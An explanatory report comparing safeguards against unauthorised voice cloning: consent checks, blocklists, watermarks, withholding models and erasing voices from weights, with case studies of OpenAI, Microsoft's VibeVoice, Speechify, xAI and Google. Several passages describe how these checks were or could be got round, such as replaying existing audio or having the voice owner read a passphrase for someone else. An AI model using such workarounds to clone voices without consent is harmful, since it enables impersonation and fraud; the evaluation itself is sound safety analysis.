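# Erasing a voice from a speech model's weights, compared with consent checks, filtering and watermarking

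## How a speech model copies a voice, and where a safeguard can act

Voice cloning uses a text-to-speech system, software that turns written text into spoken audio, to imitate a particular person's voice. For a long time, an engineer had to collect recordings of the person and train the system on them, adjusting its parameters until the output sounded like them. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, call this speaker adaptation, and reserve "zero-shot" for a newer kind of cloning that does not change the parameters. In zero-shot voice cloning, the user supplies the text and a short reference recording, and the model speaks the text in that voice, even if its training data included no recordings of that speaker. Some current models need only three seconds of audio.

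Film dubbing and accessibility tools use this ability, and so do impersonators and fraudsters. Companies that build these models have tried to limit the abuse. Some keep the model private. Others ask for evidence that the speaker agreed, check requests against a list of protected voices, or add an inaudible signal to the audio that a detector can recognise later. Since 2025 researchers have also tried to change the model's parameters so that it can no longer copy certain people, even when given a recording of them. How much this adds to the older measures depends on how the model works and, at least as much, on who has a copy of it.

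### From a reference recording to a cloned sentence

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes how one family of speech models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copies a voice. Suppose a user types a sentence and uploads three seconds of someone talking. A tokenizer cuts the sentence into short pieces and gives each piece a number. A neural network called a speaker encoder reduces the recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents who is speaking and, ideally, nothing about what they said. The main network, a language model, takes in the text and the embedding and predicts audio codes, one group after another. In one version of the model, each group covers 80 milliseconds of sound and holds 16 codes. The first code mostly carries the content of the speech, and the other fifteen add acoustic detail. A decoder then turns the codes into a waveform.

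Qwen3-TTS can also copy a voice without the embedding. The user supplies the reference recording and its transcript. The model receives the recording as audio codes and continues in the same manner with the new text, much as a text model continues a passage in the style of its opening. The Qwen Team recommends this method because it preserves prosody (rhythm and intonation) better. Three seconds of reference audio become about 600 codes. The speaker's identity is spread across all of them rather than contained in a single vector, which matters for anyone who wants to remove one voice from the model.

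Other models differ on the inside and look much the same from the outside. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RVCBench*, ran 18 open-source cloning models through one interface, which accepts a text and a reference recording. Some of these models predict codes in sequence. Others use diffusion or flow matching, which means that they start from random noise and refine it in steps until it becomes speech. Hybrids plan with a language model and produce the sound by diffusion or flow. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, write the whole operation in one line:

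$$\theta(x^s, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk=s}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $x^s$ is a recording of speaker $s$, $y$ is the text, and the right-hand side is speech that delivers $y$ in the voice of $s$. The formula does not require $s$ to appear in the training data. The model has learned from many people how voices vary and can place a new voice within that range, so deleting a person's recordings from the training data does not remove its ability to copy that person.

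The recording and the model can also be more separate than in the Qwen example. The small open model in the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) receives the voice as stored audio codes and a vector of 192 numbers that a separate network computes beforehand. No speaker encoder runs alongside the model. With this design, a safeguard that inspects uploaded audio would have nothing to check.

### Embeddings, thresholds and two kinds of error

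Speaker embeddings are also used for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Nearly every measure in this field relies on this use. *End-to-End Text-Dependent Speaker Verification* (2015) sets out the standard procedure. Engineers first train a network that produces embeddings. A speaker then enrols by providing a few utterances, from which the system builds a stored model of the voice. The system scores each new recording against the stored model and accepts it if the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

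The score is necessary because two recordings of one person almost never produce the same embedding, a point that *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) makes in its account of scoring. The simplest score is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\|e_1\| \, \|e_2\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only direction affects the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

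In a simplified example, each embedding has three numbers instead of 192. A stored recording of Anna gives (3, 4, 0), a new recording of Anna gives (4, 3, 0), and a recording of Ben gives (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The cosine similarity between Anna's two recordings is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96. Between Anna's stored recording and Ben's, it is (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48. Any threshold between 0.48 and 0.96 separates the two people correctly.

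With more people the scores overlap. Imagine ten pairs of recordings in which both come from the same person, with scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.84, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.71. Ten pairs from different people score 0.89, 0.83, 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.40. No threshold gets all twenty right:

| Threshold | Same person, rejected (false non-match) | Different people, accepted (false match) |
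|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.81 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.86 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same exercise on millions of comparisons and stresses that the right balance depends on the use. It is common to set the threshold where the two rates are equal (0.81 in the table), and their shared value is called the equal error rate. *Enkidu* (2025) chooses its threshold this way.

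The example code for Microsoft's *WavLM-Base-Plus for Speaker Verification*, a freely available verification model, uses a similarity threshold of 0.86, with a comment that the best value depends on the dataset. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, point out that the range of similarity scores also depends heavily on the verification model. A score of 0.80 might be too low for a match under one model but a confident match under another, so it would be a mistake to rank two safeguards by similarity scores from different models.

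Whether a false match or a false non-match does more harm depends on what a match triggers. With a blocklist, which is a stored set of protected voices, a match triggers a refusal. A false non-match lets a protected voice through, and a false match turns away a customer who merely sounds like someone on the list. In a consent check that compares the reference recording with a fresh recording of the person giving permission, a match allows the cloning to proceed. A false match lets one person consent on behalf of another, while a false non-match only annoys the rightful speaker. A cautious provider would therefore want a low match threshold for the blocklist and a high one for the consent check, even if both use the same verification model.

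Length makes matters worse for blocklists. A consent check compares one recording with one other, but a blocklist compares each request with every entry. Biometric Update's *How are biometric systems evaluated* gives the rule of thumb: the chance of a wrongful hit is roughly the false match rate times the number of entries. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a list of 100 voices would wrongly stop about 1 request in 100, and a list of 1,000 voices about 1 in 10. (The rule breaks down for very long lists, since the product eventually passes 100%.)

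That rate of 1 in 10,000 is the highest false match rate that NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow for biometric systems used to log in. The guidelines warn that a false match rate covers only impostors who make no effort, and doesn't account for active impersonation. They allow biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, and forbid voice comparison altogether. Similarly, some users of cloning services will deliberately alter a recording to get past a filter, and an error rate measured on ordinary recordings doesn't reliably predict how often they succeed.

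### Word error rate

Similarity scores alone can make a broken model look safe. A model that answered every request with static would never reproduce a protected voice. Researchers therefore also check whether the output is still intelligible, usually by word error rate. They feed the generated speech to an automatic transcriber, compare the transcript with the text that the model was supposed to speak, and count the differences:

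$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%$$

$S$ is the number of words the transcriber replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the intended text. If the text is "please send the signed form back by Friday" and the transcript reads "please send a signed form by Friday", one of the eight words was replaced and one was left out, so the rate is 25%. A lower rate is better, and added words can push it above 100%.

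Word error rate also includes the transcriber's own mistakes, so a small difference between two models may mean little, and figures from different transcribers need the same caution as similarity scores. Lertpetchpun and colleagues use Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Word error rate ignores the voice, so a perfectly clear sentence in the wrong voice scores 0%. A test of weight-level erasure therefore also needs similarity scores for the retained voices, those the model should still copy as well as before.

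### Where each measure acts

A provider can intervene at almost every stage between a user's first contact with a model and the finished audio:

| Measure | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Before access | Keeps the model, or a part needed for cloning, from the public |
| Consent check | Before cloning | Tests whether the speaker has agreed |
| Input blocklist | On the reference recording | Compares the recording with protected voices, then refuses or substitutes another voice |
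| Inference-time steering | Inside the model, during generation | Alters internal activations and leaves the weights unchanged |
| Weight-level erasure | Inside the model, before anyone uses it | Changes the parameters so that a protected voice no longer comes out |
| Output filter | On the generated audio | Compares the result with protected voices before delivery |
| Watermark | After generation | Adds an inaudible signal that a matching detector can read |

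An input blocklist and an output filter can use the same embeddings and the same list. The blocklist checks whose voice is in the recording the user supplied. The filter can run only after the model has generated audio, and it checks whose voice that audio resembles, whatever the user supplied.

Steering and erasure both work inside the network. Steering adds a step to each request that pushes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for that request, away from a protected speaker. Deleting that step restores the original model. Erasure retrains the model to change its weights, the stored parameters from which it computes activations, so there is no such step to delete. Kim and colleagues consider erasure successful if the new model does what the old one did for a retained speaker and, for a protected speaker, still says the text but in some other voice.

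Speakers can also act independently of the provider by adding a faint disturbance to recordings before publishing them, in the hope that cloning models will fail on them. *Enkidu* is one such tool, and Jin and colleagues include several in their benchmark. This method can protect only treated recordings, so untreated ones already in circulation can still be used to clone the voice.

### Three settings

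All of these measures can work on a provider's own servers. Once the model leaves those servers, what matters is how much the user can see, switch off and change:

| Setting | The user can see | The user can switch off | The user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The inputs and the finished audio | Nothing on the provider's servers | The inputs, and the audio after delivery |
| Open weights | The code and every parameter | Any step that runs outside the weights | The code, the activations and the parameters |
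| Fine-tuning access | Through a service, the training recordings and the audio; on downloaded weights, everything | Through a service, nothing on the servers; on downloaded weights, any outside step | The parameters, by further training on chosen recordings |

Under hosted access, the user reaches the model only through the provider, who can refuse a recording, log the request, and watermark the audio before returning it. The user can still choose the input and edit the finished file as far as it stays usable.

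Anyone who runs an open-weights model can bypass safeguards that sit outside the weights. The Qwen Team released its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits anyone to use and modify them. The developer Simon Willison, who cloned his own voice with Qwen3-TTS in January 2026, concluded that voice cloning is now open to anyone with a graphics card. A blocklist is a few lines of code that such a user can leave out. Lertpetchpun and colleagues make this argument against both filters and steering, and it is their reason for changing the weights instead. Their argument shows that outside measures fail for open models, but it does not yet show that a change to the weights would remain effective.

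A developer can also withhold part of an open model. The French laboratory Kyutai published its Kyutai TTS model in July 2025 without the network that computes voice embeddings, so that users could not clone people's voices without consent. For its smaller Pocket TTS, however, Kyutai tells users that they can clone the voice from any audio sample when they run the model on their own machine.

Fine-tuning access overlaps with open weights, since anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further, given some recordings and computing power. It is a particular threat to erasure because a user can train the erased model on the protected voice instead of relying on what the erasure left behind. This is speaker adaptation, the older way of cloning, and Azzuni and El Saddik say few-shot versions need a few seconds to five minutes of speech. Some providers offer training as a hosted service, and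 they can still check the recordings before training starts.

### Preventing a clone, tracing one, and removing a person

Consent checks, filters and erasure aim to prevent cloned audio from being made. A watermark instead helps somebody establish afterwards that a clip came from a certain model, provided that the signal is still in the clip and somebody runs the right detector. That can support a takedown or an investigation, but only after someone has made a clip of a person's voice saying words they never said.

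Honouring a removal request is narrower than prevention because it concerns one named person who has asked, whereas a consent check also covers people who have never heard of the service. Kim and colleagues write with such requests in mind, and cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the right to be forgotten. Removal is also harder in one way, because the request can mean taking the person's recordings out of the training data, deleting a stored voice profile, or ending imitation of their voice. A provider could complete both deletions and still run a model that copies the person's voice from any clip on the internet.

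To block imitation of a person's voice with a blocklist, the provider has to keep an embedding of the voice for as long as the block lasts, so that it can recognise the voice in later requests. The system therefore stores biometric data about someone who asked to be removed from it. NIST warns that storing biometric data centrally brings its own privacy risks. Erasure requires recordings of the person during retraining, but the finished model doesn't need a blocklist.

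## Withholding the model: OpenAI's Voice Engine and Microsoft's VibeVoice

While a provider keeps a cloning model to itself, outsiders cannot use it to copy anyone, so the provider needs no list of protected voices and has no match threshold to get wrong. OpenAI did something close to this with Voice Engine, which it announced in March 2024 and opened only to selected partners. Microsoft instead published VibeVoice for anyone to download in August 2025, then tried to withdraw it eleven days later.

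### What OpenAI announced and what it held back

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates Voice Engine to late 2022. People heard the model before they knew its name. It produced ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023, and from November 2023 it generated the speech for a developer text-to-speech service with six preset voices. Professional actors recorded a 15-second sample for each voice. Voice Engine generates speech by diffusion and needs no training on a new speaker.

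The six preset voices were therefore zero-shot clones, made with the actors' cooperation. Developers could use a cloning model, but OpenAI chose the reference recordings and withheld the option of supplying others.

OpenAI disclosed in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024) that a small group of partners had been testing that option since late 2023. Age of Learning, an education company, used it for voice-overs and for spoken answers to pupils. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, translated videos into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice. Dimagi gave community health workers feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox, a communication app for people with disabilities, offered its users more natural voices. Doctors at Lifespan's Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute tried the model with patients whose illness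 had impaired their speech.

Partners had to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right. They also could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices, so every clone went through an organisation OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model, but it did not describe any technical test of whether a speaker had agreed. At this stage it relied on contracts and on having few enough partners to monitor.

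For a broad release, OpenAI wanted two measures in addition to contracts. The first was "voice authentication", a consent check to verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service. The second was a "no-go voice list", which would detect and block new voices that sound too much like prominent figures. Both measures would protect a politician, but someone whose voice a stranger had copied from a holiday video would depend entirely on the consent check, because the list would cover only prominent figures.

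### From Voice Engine to custom voices

BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) relays TechCrunch's report that OpenAI had planned to launch Voice Engine to 100 developers on 7 March 2024, under the name Custom Voices. OpenAI postponed that launch and published the preview three weeks later without opening sign-ups. In May 2025 access was still limited to partners, and OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was learning from how they used the technology.

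By then OpenAI had newer speech models. *Introducing our next generation audio models*, from March 2025, also restricted those to artificial preset voices. The Decoder concluded at the time that GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model for text, images and sound, appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. That does not fit well with the statement to TechCrunch two months later, and OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy.

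Cloning from a recording did eventually reach more customers. On OpenAI's developer blog, Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access to Custom Voices, which kept the name of the abandoned launch but ran on the newer models. OpenAI still limited it to "eligible customers", citing safety. In October 2026 it added a way to create a voice without any recording: the entry for the 16th in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announces "prompt-to-voice", which makes a voice from a written description. OpenAI now documents both routes side by side:

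| | From a description | From a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Every customer of OpenAI's developer service | Eligible customers, who apply through the sales team |
| What the customer supplies | A text describing the voice | A consent recording and a sample of at most 60 seconds |
| Consent recording | None | A set phrase, read exactly |
| Limit per organisation | 100 voices | 20 voices |
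| Where the voice works | GPT-Live, OpenAI's model for live conversation | GPT-Live and several other speech services |

For the recording route, the speaker must read a set phrase, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages. In the English version, the speaker claims to be "the owner of this voice" and consents to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. The recording fails if it departs from the script or contains anything else. The service also rejects the voice sample if its speaker doesn't match the one in the consent recording. One consent recording can cover several attempts at cloning the same actor's voice.

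The consent phrase names OpenAI but not the speaker, the customer or the purpose of the clone. An actor who reads it has agreed to have a voice model made, and any limits on what the model may be used to say must come from a separate agreement. Microsoft asks for a little more in its own hosted voice service, where speakers state their name and the company that will use the voice.

The recording route has the consent check that OpenAI made a condition for broad release in 2024. The documentation does not mention a no-go list, which was also a condition, although OpenAI could run one without announcing it. Access to this route is still selective, so OpenAI has not broken its conditions for a broad release.

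The description route is broadly available and much less dangerous, because a customer cannot upload a stranger's clip. The documentation suggests describing nine qualities, such as accent, pitch and raspiness, and many people would fit any given description. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for a named person or a fictional character, and its *Service terms* (2026) forbid them to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. But creating a voice is free, so a determined customer could keep adjusting the description of a famous actor until something close came out. A no-go list would be useful here because OpenAI could compare the finished voice with protected ones, however the customer made it. OpenAI does not report how close a description can get to a real person's voice.

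OpenAI released Voice Engine only as the engine behind preset voices. There is no sign that its cloning feature ever had a general release under that name. Customers who clone a voice today use models such as GPT-Live, and OpenAI does not say whether these contain any part of Voice Engine.

### VibeVoice, released and withdrawn

According to the dated log in *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's public code repository, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, for example a podcast from a script. It came in two sizes, a 1.5B version and a larger one containing a 7B language model. Both included everything needed to copy a voice from a reference recording.

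Microsoft described the safeguards in *VibeVoice 1.5B*, the model card published with the model. It said every generated file would contain a spoken disclaimer that AI had produced it and an inaudible watermark so that others could trace it to VibeVoice. Microsoft also said it logged requests to look for patterns of abuse, hashing them so that the original text was unreadable. It prohibited cloning a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent, and prohibited live impersonation on phone or video calls.

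These would be sensible precautions for a hosted service, but most of them weaken once the model runs on someone else's computer. Anyone with an audio editor can cut out a spoken disclaimer. Microsoft can log a request only if the user's software reports it. The consent rule came with no check, so it relied on users choosing to follow it.

On 5 September Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code. In an earlier version of this notice, preserved in a user's copy of the repository, Microsoft wrote that it had disabled the repository until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible". That was a high standard for a model people had already downloaded, and the current notice omits it. On the model's documentation page, *VibeVoice-TTS*, Microsoft replaced the installation instructions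 with a single line, "Disabled due to widespread misuse." Microsoft does not say in any of these places what the misuse was or how many cases it found.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft removed the code and marked the larger model's weights as disabled, but it left the smaller model's weights in place. About a year after the upload, the file listing for Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, still included them as a 5.41 GB download.

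Other people made the missing parts available. Users had posted a backup of the project the day before Microsoft's notice. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which Eric Bezzam contributed, makes a 7B version available through Transformers, a widely used software library. It includes example code for cloning a voice from reference audio and for training the model further. The page repeats Microsoft's ban on impersonation without consent, but users can still ignore the ban, as they could in August 2025.

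Researchers who respected the withdrawal lost more than the people who prompted it. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the VibeVoice work for an oral presentation in 2026. Researchers must now reproduce that work without Microsoft's own text-to-speech code.

### Leaving out the encoder

Microsoft changed its approach for its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, released on 3 December 2025. The model is small and fast enough to begin speaking after about 300 milliseconds. Its weights are open, but Microsoft removed the "acoustic tokenizer" as one of its precautions, so that users could not create their own voice embeddings, according to the company's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*.

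An acoustic tokenizer of this kind has an encoder, which compresses a recording into a short series of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such numbers back into sound. A model always needs the decoder to speak, but it needs the encoder only when a user supplies a new voice. The card for the 1.5B model lists both, at about 340 million parameters each, while the card for the Realtime model lists only a decoder. Instead of the encoder, Microsoft provided voices that it had already converted into numbers, and told anyone who wanted a different one to contact the team. Later in December it added experimental voices in nine more languages and 11 English styles. Kyutai had made much the same choice with Kyutai TTS a few months earlier.

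Withholding the encoder suits open weights better than a blocklist does, because a user who wants the encoder has to get it from somewhere else. Developers who just need a pleasant voice lose very little and can still run the model on their own machines and study how it works.

Microsoft's own test results show that the rest of the model can still copy voices. The card reports zero-shot cloning on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, with a speaker similarity of 0.695 and a word error rate of 2.00%. The three other models compared scored between 0.625 and 0.662 on similarity. To run this test, Microsoft must have had a way to feed reference voices into the model. If the published weights are the ones it tested, they can probably still produce an unfamiliar voice if given the right numbers.

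An attacker could try to train a new encoder to work with the published decoder, or might be able to use the encoder from the 1.5B release. That encoder has the same documented design as the missing one, including the degree of compression. Microsoft does not say whether the two are interchangeable, and a shared design alone would not make them so. An attacker does not need to find out, because the complete 1.5B model already copies voices. Leaving out the encoder would have protected far more people if Microsoft had done it in August.

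Unlike the 1.5B card, the Realtime card also forbids users to reverse-engineer or modify the model or to disable its safeguards. Like the earlier consent rule, these prohibitions mostly affect people who read model cards and comply with them.

### The case for withholding, and its cost

OpenAI first offered voice cloning to a few partners, then to eligible customers, and lets everyone else create voices from descriptions. It can tighten these restrictions again. OpenAI excludes voice creation from its Zero Data Retention option, under which it stores nothing, so customers cannot create voices without leaving data behind. Requests for a deleted or revoked voice fail, so OpenAI can disable a fraudulent cloned voice without affecting the others, whereas Microsoft could only remove VibeVoice files from its own pages.

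This difference is the main argument for holding a model back while its effects are uncertain. Microsoft learned about the misuse of VibeVoice after publishing it, when it could do little about that model. If one of OpenAI's partners had misused Voice Engine, OpenAI could have ended their access the same day. A provider that holds a model back too long can still release it later.

OpenAI had concrete reasons for caution in 2024. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024), noted that New Hampshire authorities were investigating calls imitating President Biden that were made to thousands of voters just before the state's presidential primary. OpenAI also wanted to give other institutions time to prepare. It urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and asked for better ways to trace where audio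 comes from. Delay helps in this way only if institutions act on the warning, and OpenAI could not force banks to do so.

One objection to withholding Voice Engine is that voice cloning was already available. The same Associated Press report said that several start-ups sold it, some of them to the general public. A fraudster whom OpenAI turned away in 2024 could have used one of those services, and today could download Qwen3-TTS for free. BGR's Chris Smith accepts that scammers managed without OpenAI, but thinks a cheap, simple cloning tool from the makers of ChatGPT would have made the problem worse. He worries about both criminals and ordinary people who clone a friend's voice for fun, and points to the deepfakes that ChatGPT users made once they had a good image generator.

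The disagreement is about how much abuse depends on convenience. Smith's argument seems plausible for pranks and less so for organised fraud, where the money justifies some effort. It has probably also weakened since 2024, as open models have become easier to run. Neither company has published figures that would settle the matter. OpenAI's posts give no count of attempted misuse, and Microsoft doesn't put a number on "widespread".

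The harm to legitimate users is easier to see. One patient in the Lifespan pilot was a young person who had lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour. The doctors Fatima Mirza, Rohaid Ali and Konstantina Svokos restored her voice with audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Someone who has lost their speech can't use a method that needs new, long studio recordings, but many families have 15 seconds of old video. But a patient at a hospital outside the pilot could not get this from OpenAI, and the partner terms ruled out an app that would have let her recreate her voice herself.

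The wider access since then may not help such patients much. Salama presented Custom Voices as a way for organisations to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice". A hospital could apply, but OpenAI doesn't publish its eligibility criteria. Even an eligible hospital would still need the consent recording. A patient who has lost her speech cannot read the consent phrase aloud, and her school video won't contain it. OpenAI's documentation describes no alternative, though the company may make exceptions in private.

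People who know in advance that they will lose their speech could record the consent phrase and a voice sample while they still can. A voice made from a description may be exactly right for someone who has never been able to speak, and it comes close to what Livox wanted to offer, but it cannot restore a lost voice. An open model can do that from an old video, without an application or a consent phrase, but a stranger who finds the video online can use the model to copy the voice too.

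## Consent checks at hosted voice-cloning services

To clone the voice in someone's video on a hosted service, a stranger has to send the audio to a company, which can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. Some companies accept the customer's statement that the speaker agreed. Others require a recording of the speaker giving permission. The strictest give the speaker a new sentence to read, then compare that voice with the one in the sample.

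### From a ticked box to a new phrase each time

The weakest consent check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. A form that asks for the speaker's name and email address is no stronger unless the provider writes to that address. A false declaration gives the provider grounds to close the account later, but the check won't stop anyone who is prepared to lie. Mistral AI, a French company, appears to rely on its terms. Its service creates a voice from a name and an audio sample. The example request in its documentation contains no consent recording, and the company disclaims liability for non-compliant use.

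A recorded statement is stronger because it has to sound like the speaker. Microsoft treats the statement as the speaker's permission and also compares its voice with the one in the cloning data. The customer can submit a finished audio file, either as an upload or from a public web address, instead of recording the statement on the spot. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* documentation gives the exact sentence for each language, and the English one closely resembles OpenAI's set phrase.

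If the wording of the consent sentence is fixed, a recording of it can be reused indefinitely. Suppose an actor reads the sentence so that a studio can clone her voice for an audiobook. A year later, the studio submits the same recording to make a clone for an advertisement. The recording passes the check because the words and voice still match, but the actor doesn't know about the second clone.

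A provider can prevent people from reusing old consent recordings by issuing a new phrase for every request. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a version in which a language model writes two sentences for each session. One states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model. The other adds phonetic variety, so that the recording also works well as a voice sample. Each user gets a different pair, on an everyday topic such as food or the weather.

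The stronger checks answer more of a provider's questions, but none of them answers all:

| Question | Ticked box | Uploaded statement in fixed words | New phrase, transcribed and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the customer claim to have permission? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the recording contain the consent words? | No recording | Yes, if the provider transcribes it | Yes |
| Does the recording belong to this request? | No recording | Unknown | Yes |
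| Do the consent recording and the sample have the same voice? | No recording | Only if the provider compares them | Yes, apart from matching errors |
| Did a person speak the words, live? | Unknown | Unknown | Likely, but replayed or synthetic speech might pass |
| Is the speaker who the customer says it is? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did the speaker understand and accept the intended use? | Unknown | Only as far as the statement describes it | Only as far as the phrase describes it |

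### Six products in March 2025

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined voice cloning at Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It announced the results in March 2025, concluding in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies did not take basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning.

The testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that at ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo they only had to tick a box confirming their legal right to the voice, or make a similar declaration. NBC Miami pointed out that anyone with an account could have done the same with a clip from TikTok or YouTube. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name, an email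 address or both to open an account.

Resemble AI required a recording made in real time instead of an upload. According to NBC Miami, the testers easily got around this by playing existing audio. Descript required a specific spoken consent statement. NBC Miami called this the only one of the six checks that was even somewhat effective, because the statement is hard to fake without using another cloning service.

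A test like this is a good way to show that a safeguard is missing, as it was at four of the six companies. It shows much less about the other two. One employee's voice and one successful workaround are enough to prove that a check can be beaten, but not to measure how often it stops an ordinary customer who hasn't thought about how to beat it.

Consumer Reports asked companies to add a technical way of confirming the speaker's consent. It also argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law and called for stronger enforcement.

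These findings describe the products as they were in March 2025, and at least one of the four companies has since changed its procedure considerably. Speechify tells developers in *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* that it switched off the old form, which took the speaker's name and email address, on 23 September 2026. It gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it regards cloning without a check as "a safety liability".

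Under the new procedure, the developer's software sends Speechify the speaker's full name and receives a phrase. The phrase works once, expires soon and is valid only for the developer's account. The speaker reads it aloud, and the software sends the recording to Speechify together with the voice sample. Speechify transcribes the recording, then checks the words against the phrase and the voice against the sample. It reports a misread phrase and a mismatched voice as separate errors, and does not clone the voice in either case.

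Speechify originally checked only the words in the consent recording, so a customer could upload somebody else's voice, read the phrase themselves and pass. According to Speechify's API update notice, the service now checks "who is speaking, not only what they said". An error code for a mismatched voice already existed, but the service had never returned it. Without a speaker match, a new phrase proves only that somebody was available to read it.

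Voices that customers created with a name and an email address before the new rule still work, so anyone who cloned a stranger that way may still have the clone. The rule applies to Speechify's service for developers, and its consumer app may work differently.

### xAI's claim that nobody can clone someone else

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, launched voice cloning in 2026 with a two-step check and a bold claim. According to xAI's *Custom Voices* announcement, "you can't clone someone else's voice", and an existing recording won't work either. The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature* passed this on as the company's own statement.

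The customer first reads a passphrase aloud in xAI's web console. A speech recogniser transcribes it while the customer speaks, and the system compares the transcript with the expected words. The customer then records about a minute of natural speech. The system computes a speaker embedding from each recording and compares the two. If they match, the clone is ready in under two minutes.

The transcript shows that the microphone picked up the right words. xAI says this step confirms the speaker's "intent and presence", but real-time transcription shows only when the sound arrived, not whether it came from a person or a loudspeaker. How well the check works also depends a lot on whether the passphrase changes, because a fixed phrase would be easier to prepare for. xAI's demonstration uses "My voice is my key", and the announcement does not say whether every customer gets a different phrase.

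Comparing the embeddings shows whether the passphrase and the longer recording sound like the same speaker. This catches a customer who reads the phrase in their own voice and then submits a recording of somebody else, which is probably the most common form of casual abuse. But the customer supplies both recordings, and neither is tied to an identity document or anything else that would show whose voice it is.

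The check cannot tell whether a cloned voice belongs to the account holder. Suppose Ben opens an account and Anna reads the passphrase and the minute of speech for him. Both recordings are in her voice, so they pass the check, and Ben's account now contains a clone of Anna's voice. If she agreed, nothing has gone wrong. xAI advertises uses that need this, such as delivering a chief executive's keynote in several languages, which an employee would probably set up. But the check would give the same result if Ben had misled Anna about what he wanted the clone for.

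The claim about existing recordings has a different problem. xAI's developer documentation for *Custom Voices*, updated on 15 October 2026, describes another way to create a voice. Customers with an enterprise contract can send a reference file of up to 120 seconds directly to the service, and they don't have to supply anything else. The accepted formats include two for video. The documentation mentions no passphrase and no second recording to compare with the file.

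The announcement promised that every custom voice would go through both steps. Under the published procedure, however, a company with the right contract can clone a voice from an existing recording, although xAI may vet its enterprise customers or check their files in ways it does not describe. The claim that you can't clone someone else's voice seems to apply only to the console, and even there you can do so if the person takes part or if you can imitate them well enough to pass the voice match.

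xAI limits the service in other ways. It offers custom voices only in the United States, excluding Illinois, and allows each team 30 of them unless it agrees to more. Other customers cannot use a team's voices.

### Google's conditions for copying a voice

Google added what it calls voice replication to its Gemini text-to-speech models in September 2026. Constantin's *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (2026) reports that the customer supplies a 30-second sample and a spoken consent recording from the voice's owner. Google checks that the consent recording matches the speaker in the sample before it creates the voice. Digital Trends' *New Gemini TTS can now replicate voices and act out scripts* adds that the sample must be of the customer's own voice or one they have the rights to use.

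Google's rule explicitly allows for a customer who is not the speaker, while xAI's slogan does not. Google's wording more accurately reflects what the technology can do. A customer who claims the rights to an actor's voice needs the actor to make the consent recording, which Google can compare with the sample. The comparison cannot show whether the actor signed a contract or whether the contract covers the customer's plans.

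Google requires a consent recording from developers too. Its *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* guide lists both reference audio and consent audio as required to replicate a voice, whether on the AI Studio website or through the Gemini API, the interface that other companies' software uses. xAI's enterprise instructions mention only a reference file at the same step.

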